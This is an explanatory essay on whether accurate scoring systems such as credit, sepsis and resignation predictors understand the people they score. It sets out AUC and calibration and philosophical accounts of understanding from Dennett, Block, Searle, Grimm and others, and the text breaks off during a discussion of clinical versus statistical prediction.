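# Does Predicting People Well Mean Understanding Them?

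## What a score is and what the question asks

A score is a number or rank that a system assigns to a person as a prediction of some outcome or trait. Lenders score borrowers on their risk of missing payments, hospitals score patients on their risk of falling dangerously ill, and schools score pupils on their risk of dropping out. More than 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use such scores when making decisions about defendants, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). In Germany, the credit bureau SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, which is nearly every adult in the country according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the national federation of consumer organisations.

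Some of these systems predict well. People disagree about whether this shows that the systems understand those they score, partly because philosophers disagree about what understanding a person takes. The dispute matters in practice because a bank or court that believes its system understands people has a reason, possibly a bad one, to let the score determine its decisions.

### From records to a decision

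Every scoring system starts from records of people whose outcomes are already known. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example, the credit model that the digital bank Nubank uses in credit decisions for over 100 million customers. The training data has 203 million rows. Each row pairs a customer on a given date with a yes or no for whether that customer was 65 days late on a payment six months later.

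The bank wants to predict the target, in this case a failure to repay, but what it has on file is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the target. Lenders define default differently. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the Danish lender Nykredit and defines default as falling more than 90 days behind within 12 months, or meeting one of several other criteria in that time, such as bankruptcy. A customer who is 70 days late has defaulted by Nubank's definition, but that lateness alone is not a default by Nykredit's.

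A proxy can differ from its target even more than that. Researchers who test early-warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, commonly count a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and started antibiotics, so they count a patient whose infection nobody suspected as healthy. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, argue that problems at this stage, with the framing and the data, can undermine the case for using a predictive tool at all.

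Once they have records and a proxy, the developers fit a rule. They choose features, the facts about each person that go into the calculation, and a program adjusts the weight of each feature to match the rule's outputs to the recorded outcomes as closely as it can. Brunholm and colleagues write that logistic regression is the industry standard in credit. This method multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. SCHUFA uses logistic regression together with gradient tree boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it.

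When a new person turns up, the rule produces a score from that person's features, which turns a count of past cases into a statement about an individual. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes this as converting past performance into future confidence, a move so common that people seldom notice it. SCHUFA says openly that it assigns each consumer to statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past.

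In the last step, somebody makes a decision by comparing the score with a threshold or weighing it alongside other information, as banks do with the SCHUFA score when they check a loan application. The score and the decision are distinct, but in practice the score can effectively be the decision. The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a score counts as an automated decision when it is decisive for whether a contract is made. The person scored then has a right to human review and may contest the result.

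### Two measures of accuracy

The two properties of a score that matter most for what follows are whether it ranks people correctly and whether its numbers mean what they appear to mean.

The usual measure of ordering is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Suppose a bank scored five customers, of whom Ana and Bruno later defaulted while Carla, Dario and Elif did not. Pairing each defaulter with each non-defaulter gives six pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the defaulter had the higher score.

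| | Defaulted? | Original score | Score divided by 100 | Same score for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 80% | 0.8% | 40% |
| Bruno | yes | 40% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Carla | no | 50% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Dario | no | 20% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Elif | no | 10% | 0.1% | 40% |
| **AUC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| **Average score** | | 40% | 0.4% | 40% |

In the original scores Ana ranks above all three non-defaulters, which gives three correct pairs. Bruno ranks above Dario and Elif but below Carla, which gives two more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

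Dividing every score by 100 doesn't change the order within any pair, so the AUC stays at 0.83, although the bank would now think that hardly anyone was at risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point about a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If its outputs were divided by 100, the AUC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

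The division destroys calibration. A system is well calibrated if about 30% of the people it scores at 30% go on to have the outcome. Five customers are too few to check this properly, but of 1,000 customers who all scored 30%, roughly 300 should default. The last column of the table shows the opposite failure. Giving everyone a score of 40% matches the overall rate, since two of the five customers defaulted, but it doesn't distinguish Ana from Elif. Every pair is tied, and a tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUC falls to 0.5.

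Which property matters depends on the use. A clinic with twenty open appointments only needs the scores to rank patients in the right order. A judge who hears that a defendant has a 30% risk of reoffending needs that figure to match the rate at which such defendants reoffend. A high AUC does not guarantee this, as *Forks Over Knives* (2020) stresses in its discussion of criminal-justice tools.

An outsider can calculate either measure from the scores and what happened afterwards, without knowing how the system works. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a commercial product, the Epic Sepsis Model, on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 and plotted calibration for each site. Although the manufacturer had switched from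 a form of logistic regression to boosted trees between versions, the researchers could evaluate both versions in the same way.

### What is inside the system

Two systems with the same AUC and the same calibration may therefore have nothing in common internally. One extreme is a formula that fits on a sheet of paper, such as SCHUFA's new score, which runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. A person with no missed payments on record gets 264 points. Somebody who has just settled one gets 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. The score also counts inquiries from online shops, phone companies and similar businesses. None or one in the past year gives 99 points, two give 71, three give 40, and four or more give zero. SCHUFA counts inquiries purely because payment defaults are statistically more frequent among people with several of them. No criterion covers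 why a person has been buying things on account.

The older version of Nubank's model for predicting late payment used 291 features, some of them hand-made summaries such as average spending over a period. The new version adds a neural network with 330 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Engineers turn each transaction into a short series of codes for its direction, size and date, followed by the words of its description. They first train the network to predict the next code in a customer's history, much as developers train a language model to predict the next word, without specifying which habits matter. Once the network has processed a history, it produces a list of 1,024 numbers, which the engineers use as a summary of the customer. They then train the network further, together with the 291 features, to predict late payment.

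Such a list is a learned representation. A representation is a pattern inside a system that stands for something and that later processing can use. The 1,024 numbers meet this definition in a weak sense, since they vary with how customers spend and the final stage of scoring uses them. Good performance does not reveal what any one of them stands for. A learned representation is also not automatically richer than a hand-made one. The combined model improved the AUC by 1.25% in relative terms (from 0.800 to 0.810, say), a large gain by the bank's standards, but in a smaller test the network alone did worse than the hand-made features alone.

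Learned representations invite talk of understanding because they transfer from one task to another. *PRAGMA* (2026) presents a family of networks from the financial company Revolut in which a single pre-trained network supports credit scoring, fraud detection, product recommendation and several other tasks. It is natural to think that such a network must represent the customer in general, and not just the signs of a likely default.

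Sometimes a representation seems to be about a state of mind. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, discuss a network that other researchers had trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable so closely that this unit alone was a state-of-the-art predictor of sentiment. Li and colleagues count the unit's activity as a model of the writer's state of mind, in a deliberately minimal sense of "model".

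An internal model in a fuller sense is a set of representations whose relations mirror those in the thing modelled, so that the system can work out what would happen. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. A credit network, for example, might have one pattern for a customer's income and another for the rent. If lowering the income pattern while holding the rent pattern fixed also lowered the network's representation of the money available for loan repayments, the network would have a small model of a household budget. A rule based only on the tendency of people with certain transaction codes to pay late would have no such model, even if it gave every customer the same score as the network. Li and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that can predict every board position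 in tic-tac-toe perfectly, though it seems unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

### Three questions

We can ask three questions about a scoring system: whether it predicts well, whether it contains a model of the person, and whether acting on its score is permissible.

Prediction and understanding call for different evidence. To test prediction, one compares scores with outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) states that a test result carries over to new people from the same population only if the test data are independent of the system, randomly sampled, and large enough. To find out whether the system has an internal model, one has to look inside it or devise tests on which a model and a shortcut would give different answers. Whether one may act on the score depends on matters that neither inquiry covers. Freiesleben and Zezulka list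 three: whether the decision rule serves its purpose, whether it is fair across groups, and whether it harms the wider system.

The sepsis study shows that a model can be accurate by a standard measure and still be of doubtful use. At one of the four health systems the model reached an AUC of 0.92, but at an alarm threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only one alert in five was correct. Of every 1,000 patients there, about 18 developed sepsis, and the alarm caught about 11 of them. It also went off for roughly 4% of the other 982, or about 39 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many nurses are on the ward and how bad a missed case is. Van Calster and colleagues make the general point that good ordering and good calibration cannot show that a model should be used. Surgeons who operate extensively on everyone with a 10% or higher risk of ovarian cancer accept up to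 nine such operations on benign tumours for each malignant one, and only a view about harms and benefits can justify that ratio. Liu and colleagues add that some deployed systems have failed to improve people's outcomes even though their predictions were accurate on the data used to train them.

A score can also predict accurately without capturing a person's situation, as the complaints that vzbv gathered about the new SCHUFA score illustrate. One man reported more than €300,000 in available funds, no debts, and a score of 695. He may well be right that the score misses his situation, but his case does not show that it predicts badly. That depends on how often people with 695 points default, and vzbv itself warns that its cases permit no conclusions about frequency. Another consumer asked what a flat had to do with finances. Time at the current address is one of the score's twelve criteria.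 If it correlates with repayment, SCHUFA could defend it as a predictor, but this would not answer the consumer's question, which was about reasons.

People infer from accurate prediction that the predictor also understands the person and is fit to act on the prediction. In ordinary life they have decent grounds for this. A friend who can foresee how someone will take bad news can usually do so because she knows what that person cares about, and the same knowledge makes her the right one to break it. Among human beings, prediction, understanding and fitness to act go together often enough for one to count as evidence of the others. A system fitted to 203 million rows of payment records reaches its accuracy in a way no friend could, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of the other two. Institutional habits also encourage the inference. Accuracy has a standard measure, and Liu and colleagues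 observe that most of these systems are tested for predictive accuracy without any mechanism that holds them to good results in use. Institutions also commission scores in order to make decisions, which are already pending when the scores arrive.

Whether it is a mistake to infer understanding from accurate prediction depends on what it means to understand a person. If understanding were only reliable prediction across a wide enough range of situations, a broad enough record of accuracy would establish it, and nobody would need to examine how the predictor works.

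## What it takes to understand a person

Suppose an employer uses software to estimate each employee's chance of resigning. About one employee in ten resigns in a typical spring, but in November the software gives Marta, an engineer, an 80% chance of doing so. She resigns in April. Philosophers have given four main accounts of what it would take for the software to understand her: predicting her well, grasping what her decisions depend on, having an internal model that tracks her, and seeing why her decisions make sense to her. The accounts overlap, and several philosophers combine parts of them.

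### Prediction and compression

People predict one another mostly by treating each other as creatures with beliefs and wants. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, without tracing the light from the brick to his eyes or the signals along his nerves. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. You assume that something is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that any object counts as an intentional system if assuming it is rational helps you predict it, so some computers qualify.

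This can make beliefs look like a convenient fiction. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replied with a test for when a pattern is real. He printed grids of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, then added random errors. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, the same grid can be described by a short rule plus about 90 bits of corrections, since giving the position of each error takes about ten bits. For Dennett, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Beliefs and desires pass this test because they describe what people do far more briefly than physics could.

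Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule, to show how much work can be saved. In principle, a grid of about ten trillion cells could contain a chess-playing computer. One observer could forecast what the grid will do by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. Another, who realises that the grid is playing chess, can forecast the next move by working out White's best one. That forecast is riskier, since the program may play badly, but it takes only a moment.

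Dennett asked what it is to have beliefs, and explaining what it is to understand someone who has them takes a further step. If a person's beliefs and desires are patterns in what she does, then a predictor that has picked up those patterns seems to have missed nothing. Dennett grants that people want more from each other than predictions, but he holds that being able to interpret someone's actions depends on being able to predict them.

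*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) traces a tradition linking understanding to compression and prediction, from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, whose slogan was "comprehension is compression", to Ilya Sutskever, a leading designer of today's language models. Sutskever argues that a system can predict the next word very well only if it has grasped the reality that led someone to write that word. To name the culprit reliably in a detective story, for instance, the system has to keep track of facts, lies and motives rather than guess "the butler" every time.

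Information theory makes the link between prediction and compression exact. An event to which one gave probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits, which is also the length of the shortest code for recording it. With the one-in-ten baseline, Marta's resignation costs 3.3 bits. With the software's 80% it costs 0.3. Had she stayed, the software would have done worse than the baseline, at 2.3 bits against 0.15, so a single hit proves little. Queloz and Beckmann state the general condition. Let L(D) be the length of the raw data, L(M) the length of the model, and L(D|M) the length of what remains to be recorded once one has the model. The model compresses the data if

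L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

But different descriptions can shorten the same records. Johannes Kepler compressed Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions into three laws. A stenographer could also compress them by rewriting them in shorthand. Only Kepler's laws let you work out where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression alone doesn't show what has been understood, because it may exploit the structure of the heavens or only that of the notation. In a similar example from Dennett, two gamblers bet on different patterns in the same noisy data and both get rich. So software that beats the one-in-ten baseline has found some real pattern in the staff records, but that pattern may not be the employees' beliefs and wants.

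Someone can predict flawlessly and still miss that pattern. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. They fail to see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Someone who equates understanding with prediction can reply that the test was too narrow. The Martians would fail if they had to say which other movements would have placed the same order, and the stenographer would fail on Venus. This reply is fair, but it means that accuracy on one task, such as forecasting resignations, no longer establishes understanding.

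Queloz and Beckmann themselves identify understanding with the possession of a mental model of how a domain hangs together, and call compression its "shadow". In their view people have a concept of understanding because track records are short and slow to collect. Before trusting a doctor or learning from a teacher, one can probe for understanding in a few minutes. They list five signs to look for:

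- explaining something concisely from underlying principles
- predicting new data accurately
- coping with hard cases unlike those already seen
- answering questions about what would happen if conditions were different
- making errors that follow a pattern, as opposed to failing erratically

A score alone can show that a system predicts accurately, and a long enough series of scores may show how well it handles hard cases and whether its errors follow a pattern. But scores don't include explanations or answers to questions about different conditions. Queloz and Beckmann also say that the signs of understanding work because it is hard, at least for people, to show them all consistently without having a model. A machine with a very different memory may not face the same difficulty.

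### A table that holds a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions all make sense, and store them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its next line. When the judge answers, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine can converse as well as an intelligent person for an hour, but Block concludes that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because all it does is look things up.

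The example shows that giving the right answers isn't enough for understanding, even if the answers would be right whatever was asked over an hour. Understanding also depends on how the answers come about. Showing the five signs isn't enough either, because the table could contain excellent explanations and sensible replies to hypothetical questions.

Good answers can still be good evidence of understanding, because the table would be too large to build. If the judge has 1,000 reasonable things to say at each turn and speaks twenty times, the table needs replies to 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different conversation histories, while the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block accepts that nobody could build the machine, but holds that a claim about what understanding is must apply to possible machines as well as actual ones. Critics answer that this impossibility makes conversation a good test, because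 any real thing that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations. Both sides can be right, since Block is making a claim about what understanding is and his critics are discussing how to detect it.

The critics' reply is weak when the task is narrow. Suppose a score depends on twelve facts about a person, each sorted into five bands. There are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible combinations, and a table with a score for each would fit on a phone. Good performance on such a task is no evidence that the system does more than look up scores in a table. Most scores that institutions assign to people are far closer to this case than to an hour of open conversation.

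### Grasping what depends on what

A second tradition starts from the difference between understanding and knowing facts. A person can know that it is raining and know little else about the weather. Understanding concerns how things are connected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), one common view is that these connections are relations of dependence, the most familiar being causation.

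Grimm (2017), in *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue*, describes an eight-year-old who sees someone let go of a helium balloon for the first time. She wonders whether it rose because of its colour, the time of day, or the person who released it. After more observation, she settles on the strange gas. She now has some understanding of why the balloon rose, because she has distinguished a real dependence from several spurious ones. She can therefore answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "what if things had been different?" questions. For example, she can say that a red balloon would have risen too, but a balloon without helium would not. If she later learns that helium rises because it is lighter than air, her understanding deepens and she can answer more of these questions, such as whether hydrogen would also rise.

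Psychologists represent such knowledge as a causal map, in which arrows between variables show how a change in one would affect others. Grimm calls these maps "mobile". To grasp one, a person must be able to imagine changing a variable and work out what would follow, not just agree that the map is correct.

This account is appealing because it separates causes from symptoms, which accuracy alone does not do. Imagine that the software gave Marta a high score because she had booked no summer leave, and employees without summer leave often quit. The forecast may be excellent, but she had booked no leave because she already planned to quit. If her manager had made her book two weeks in August, the software's score would probably have dropped. Someone who understood her decision would know that she would still have quit.

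An example from Bradford Skow challenges the account. A person can know that litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid, and still not understand why it turned red. Skow says the person must also see how the acid turns it red. If Skow is right, knowing what depends on what isn't enough for understanding. Grimm and others reply that this demand would rule out most everyday understanding. People understand that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions, and few of them could describe the chemistry. It is probably better to treat understanding as a matter of degree, as Paulina Sliwa does when she grants that such people understand, though perhaps not a lot. On that view, a manager who knows only that engineers leave when their bonuses shrink understands a little about them.

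Other critics doubt that understanding takes any special ability. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too, since I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it been green. Kareem Khalifa argues that understanding something is just knowing a correct explanation of it. This dispute matters less for judging prediction scores than it might seem, because a forecast without an explanation falls short of understanding on Khalifa's view too.

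The psychologist Frank Keil found that people frequently believe they understand how a helicopter stays up, or how pedalling drives a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. Feeling that you understand something is therefore weak evidence that you do, and the same applies to feeling that a machine understands people.

### A model that tracks its target

Block's table could pass any finite list of what-if questions, so the questions can test for understanding but cannot define it. This suggests looking for understanding in whatever produces the answers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a definition designed to fit machines as well as people. A system understands some property of a target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

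1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model systematically tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the terms of the model with those of the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive facts about the property, at least approximately.

A table, the extreme case of memorisation, does not meet this definition. A memorising system grows with the number of cases it covers, whereas a model grows only with the complexity of the regularities behind them. The definition also covers understanding that nobody puts into words. A child who sorts unfamiliar pets into cats and dogs has learned something about cats and dogs, and an athlete who catches a ball has a working model of how balls fly, without using any physics. Freeborn deliberately keeps the definition minimal. It leaves out causal mechanisms, for instance,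 so a system could satisfy it and still do badly on some of Woodward's questions.

By this standard, Freeborn credits many neural networks with real but "fractured" understanding, made up of locally reliable pieces with few general principles to unify them. Queloz and Beckmann allow for something similar, which they call opaque understanding, where a model predicts very well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. They attribute the neatness of human understanding partly to social life, because people have to show others what they understand to earn their trust and to teach them. A network trained only for accuracy is under no comparable pressure to make its understanding neat.

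The weak point is the connection between model and target. A network can compress its training data by using a shortcut, such as recognising the typical background of a photograph instead of the animal in it. Its internal structure then tracks something other than what its users care about. Freeborn's second and third conditions exclude such cases in principle, but somebody still has to find out whether a given network meets them, and high accuracy on similar photographs doesn't show that it does.

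Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) examines what people can come to understand by using a model, rather than whether the model itself understands anything. She argues that a lack of evidence linking the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty, limits understanding more than the model's complexity or opacity does. Dermatologists have long had independent grounds for connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to what they understand. No such evidence supports a network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs, which might be responding to face shape, grooming or camera angle. An employer using software to predict resignations is closer to the second case, unless separate research shows why the recorded facts should bear on people's decisions to leave.

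One can accept all this and still hold, as John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagines an English speaker who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shape and follows the rules to pass out other characters, which readers outside take for a native speaker's answers. The person understands none of the Chinese. Since a computer also does nothing but manipulate symbols by their shape, Searle concludes that it can't understand them just by running a program.

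Searle's argument is broader than Block's. Block's verdict on his machine depends on the machine's crude method, so it leaves open whether a better organised computer would understand. Searle's argument is meant to apply however sophisticated the rulebook is, even if it encodes a detailed model of the world. If it works, neither behaviour nor an internal model guarantees understanding.

Most critics give what Searle called the systems reply. They argue that the person in the room is only one component, like a part of a brain, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was in that person's head, and still wouldn't understand a word. The critics respond that one head might then contain two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. A different reply would put the program in a robot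 with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols connect with things. Searle objected that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

Searle's room establishes beyond dispute only that a part of a system can carry out every step of a process that produces good answers without understanding them. Concluding that the whole system doesn't understand them either requires Searle's intuition that nothing else in the room could understand, which many philosophers don't share. The argument also leaves Freeborn's question open. Researchers can look inside networks for a model that tracks its target, or prove theorems about when success requires one, even if Searle is right that such a model would not amount to understanding.

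### Predicting people without explaining them

Dennett made prediction the basis of interpreting people. Kristin Andrews disputes this. In *Knowing mental states*, she argues that we predict intentional behaviour mostly by statistical induction, much as we can predict some physical events we can't explain, and that explaining the behaviour requires something else. Her book *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012) develops the argument at length.

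In *Reading people or reading minds*, a summary of the book, Andrews illustrates the difference with two Sherlock Holmes stories. In one, Holmes wants to find a photograph that Irene Adler has hidden. He reasons that she wants to keep it safe and knows where it is, so he stages a fire and watches where she reaches. In the other, he is looking for Neville St. Clair, a respectable man last seen at the window of an opium den. He reasons from what sort of man St. Clair is, using social norms, stereotypes and past behaviour. Andrews holds that we mostly make everyday predictions in this second way, expecting people to do what they usually do, what their role requires, or what we would do ourselves.

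Part of Andrews's evidence comes from a standard test in which a child sees someone put an object in one box and leave before it is moved to another. Children of about four correctly say that the person will look in the first box. Many psychologists take this to show that the children attribute a false belief, but Andrews suggests that the children may only have learned that people look for things where they left them. When she and Peter Verbeek asked children who had passed the test why the person looked there, the most common kind of answer was "Because that's where she left it." These data are unpublished, and children who understand belief could give the same answer without mentioning it. Ian Apperly and colleagues provide firmer support, having found that adults take longer to answer questions about what someone believes than about where an object is, unless they have been told to keep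 track of the belief. So people do not seem to track beliefs automatically.

According to Andrews, we attribute beliefs and desires mainly to explain behavior, especially when someone we care about does something odd. She imagines an ancestor with no concept of belief who notices that whenever he finds food and calls out, others come and take it. He stops calling and keeps the food. He can predict and manipulate the others, but he doesn't know why this works.

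If Andrews is right, predicting people well is weaker evidence of understanding them than it seems, even between friends. A friend who knows that you will order the fish may know only that you always do. Andrews allows an important exception for unusual situations, where past patterns no longer help and one has to make sense of what a person is doing before predicting what they will do next. Correct predictions of people acting out of character would therefore be better evidence of understanding than any number of correct predictions of routine behavior. Accuracy figures for scoring systems usually average over both kinds of prediction.

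### Seeing it from the person's side

Andrews has in mind explanations that give a person's reasons, and many philosophers have thought that grasping reasons differs in kind from grasping causes. Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) held that the human sciences deal with lived experience, which includes emotions and acts of will as well as beliefs. On Frederick Beiser's reading, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dilthey thought we understand an episode in someone's life only once we see what part it plays in realising that person's basic values. R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943) said a historian can study thoughts either by charting from outside how they depend on each other or by rethinking them. He held that historians look through events "to discern the thought within them".

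Grimm defends a modern version of this idea against the dependence account, which he himself favours for the natural world. Imagine a traveller from a distant species who studies a man until it knows exactly how his beliefs, desires, loves and fears depend on one another. The traveller could predict what the man would do in all sorts of circumstances, but he might still complain that it didn't really understand him. Grimm thinks the complaint is justified, because the traveller doesn't know what it is like to be human. He mainly means that it cannot take up the man's concerns and imagine caring about what he cares about, rather than that it doesn't know how coffee tastes or garlic smells. Empathic understanding is a grasp of how a person's situation and reasons look from that person's own point of view.

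Grimm's best example comes from the classicist Mary Beard. Standing in the ruins of Ephesus, where Romans bought slaves, Beard said that to understand the buyers "rather than just deplore" them, one has to ask what they thought they were doing. She guesses that they thought they were shopping, and worried about being cheated. To understand them this way, one has to uncover assumptions so familiar to the buyers that they never stated them, and set aside one's own. Grimm describes the task as seeing under what "aspects of the good" people acted, which can be done even when the acts are repugnant and without approving of them.

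Empathic understanding has attracted heavy criticism. Positivist philosophers of the mid-twentieth century objected that people easily project their own concerns onto others. They added that reliving an experience does not explain it, since people can live through something without being able to say why it happened. Critical theorists argue that the real sources of behaviour, such as economic pressure or unacknowledged motives, often affect people without their knowledge. Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that nobody can step outside their own outlook.

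Empathy risks projection, and a vivid sense of knowing how someone feels can be wrong. Empathic judgements therefore need checking against what people say, do and write, and historians do check them. Grimm answers the worry that full understanding is out of reach by arguing that understanding comes in degrees. Critical theorists have a good case that a person's own view of a situation is incomplete, and Jürgen Habermas concluded that one has to move back and forth between that view and the social structures around it. Even if these objections are right, a map of causes may still leave out what the Romans saw in the slave market.

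Morales-Carbonell (2021), in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, raises a subtler objection. To understand people in Grimm's sense is to recognise that what they want is worth wanting. Morales-Carbonell argues that we recognise this by ordinary methods. We conclude that Sven can find chocolate desirable because he has eaten it before, because his sister, who resembles him, likes it, or because we can imagine him eating it. We learn what we ourselves can desire in much the same ways. Much of what Grimm regards as a separate kind of understanding would then be a grasp of structure after all. Morales-Carbonell thinks the exception is the case in which we bring ourselves to desire what the other person desires. If this is right, a machine could in principle acquire a good deal of empathic understanding by modelling people in the usual way, but only something that can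 want things could acquire the rest.

Olivia Bailey's *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (2022) suggests that what prediction leaves out is an understanding of the other person's emotions. Bailey defines humane understanding as directly grasping how another person's emotions make sense, and argues that only empathy provides it, because one has to imagine the other's situation in an emotionally engaged way. You may know that a friend is afraid, and what caused the fear, without appreciating how the situation makes fear a fitting response. Bailey also argues that people need others to understand them in this way and value it for its own sake, whether or not it leads to better treatment. This would explain why people can feel unrecognised even when others predict them accurately.

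Second-person views focus on what happens between two people rather than on what goes on in the observer. Shaun Gallagher, for example, argues that we normally make sense of others by interacting with them, and only occasionally by theorising about them or simulating them. In a conversation, the other person can correct a wrong interpretation. Gadamer similarly thought that understanding grows when two outlooks change each other in dialogue. Making interaction a strict requirement goes too far, because historians could then never understand the dead. A more defensible claim is that interaction gives access to a person's reasons that observation alone rarely provides, and software that scores employees without speaking to them relies on observation alone.

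### The resignation in spring

Marta's colleagues eventually hear the full story. Her mother had fallen ill in another city, and Marta wanted to live nearby. She waited until the company paid its annual bonus in March. The software had no record of her mother and relied on the empty leave calendar.

Anyone who equates understanding with prediction would want to know whether the software beats the one-in-ten baseline across the whole staff, and whether it still does so at another company or after the leave rules change. If it did so over a wide enough range of questions about these people, then on this view it would understand them.

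Someone who looks for dependence still needs to know what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Marta might have left in October if the company had paid the bonus in September, and she might have stayed if it had let her work from her mother's city. Software that relies on the leave calendar cannot be used to work out either possibility, however accurate its predictions have been.

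Suppose a later version of the software gets both answers right. A defender of the model account would ask how it reached them. It might represent Marta's family ties and income and work out what follows when one of them changes, or it might have stored the outcomes of many similar cases. To find out, one would have to examine the software's internal workings, then check that whatever seems to represent family ties actually varies with employees' family ties.

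Even with all of this in place, Dilthey or Bailey would still ask whether the software grasps why Marta thought being near her mother was worth losing a job she liked. A colleague who has nursed a parent might see why at once but still be a poor forecaster. In November, knowing how torn Marta was, he might have put her chances of leaving at 50%. That would have been less accurate than the software's 80%, even though he understood why she might go and why she might stay.

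## How simple formulas predict people

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would commit further crimes after release. He picked 21 facts about each man, including his age, the type of offence and whether he had held a job, and gave him one point for each fact in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

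Nobody would say this sum understands a prisoner, because it doesn't represent what he wants and can't be used to work out what he would do if his brother offered him a job. So if adding up points predicts people as well as an expert or a large neural network does, that level of accuracy can't by itself be a sign of understanding.

### Clinicians against formulas

Burgess compared his sum with the judgement of two prison psychiatrists, using data on 1,000 men. Recht reports that when the psychiatrists predicted a man would keep out of trouble, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%. When they predicted a violation, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%. Burgess's rule predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. Its predictions were correct for 86% of the men predicted to succeed and 51% of those predicted to fail. It also made a prediction for every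 man, whereas the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected a dozen more such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He required the clinician and the statistical rule to work from the same information and choose from a short list of possible outcomes. Under those conditions, the rules were seldom worse than the clinicians and often much better. Later reviews found similar results. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues examined 136 predictions. Formulas did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review of 48 predictions found that statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

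Even a very crude formula can predict people better than experts do. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a classic case from a university department whose professors read each graduate applicant's whole file and rated the applicant from 1 to 6. A member of the department put each applicant's grades, test scores and the rigour of their college on a common scale and added them up. The total predicted first-year performance better than the professors' ratings did.

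Equal weights are almost certainly the wrong weights, but a formula with the wrong weights can still predict well. As Del Giudice (2024) explains in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, prediction error comes from bias and variance. Bias is a tendency to be wrong in the same direction every time. Variance is how much a formula's predictions would change if someone fitted it to a different sample. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, which adds variance. Equal weights ignore the sample, so they are biased but stable, and they can predict better than fitted weights when there are few cases.

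### Why the formula wins

Recht argues that formulas beat human judgment almost by definition when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and each side is scored by its average performance.

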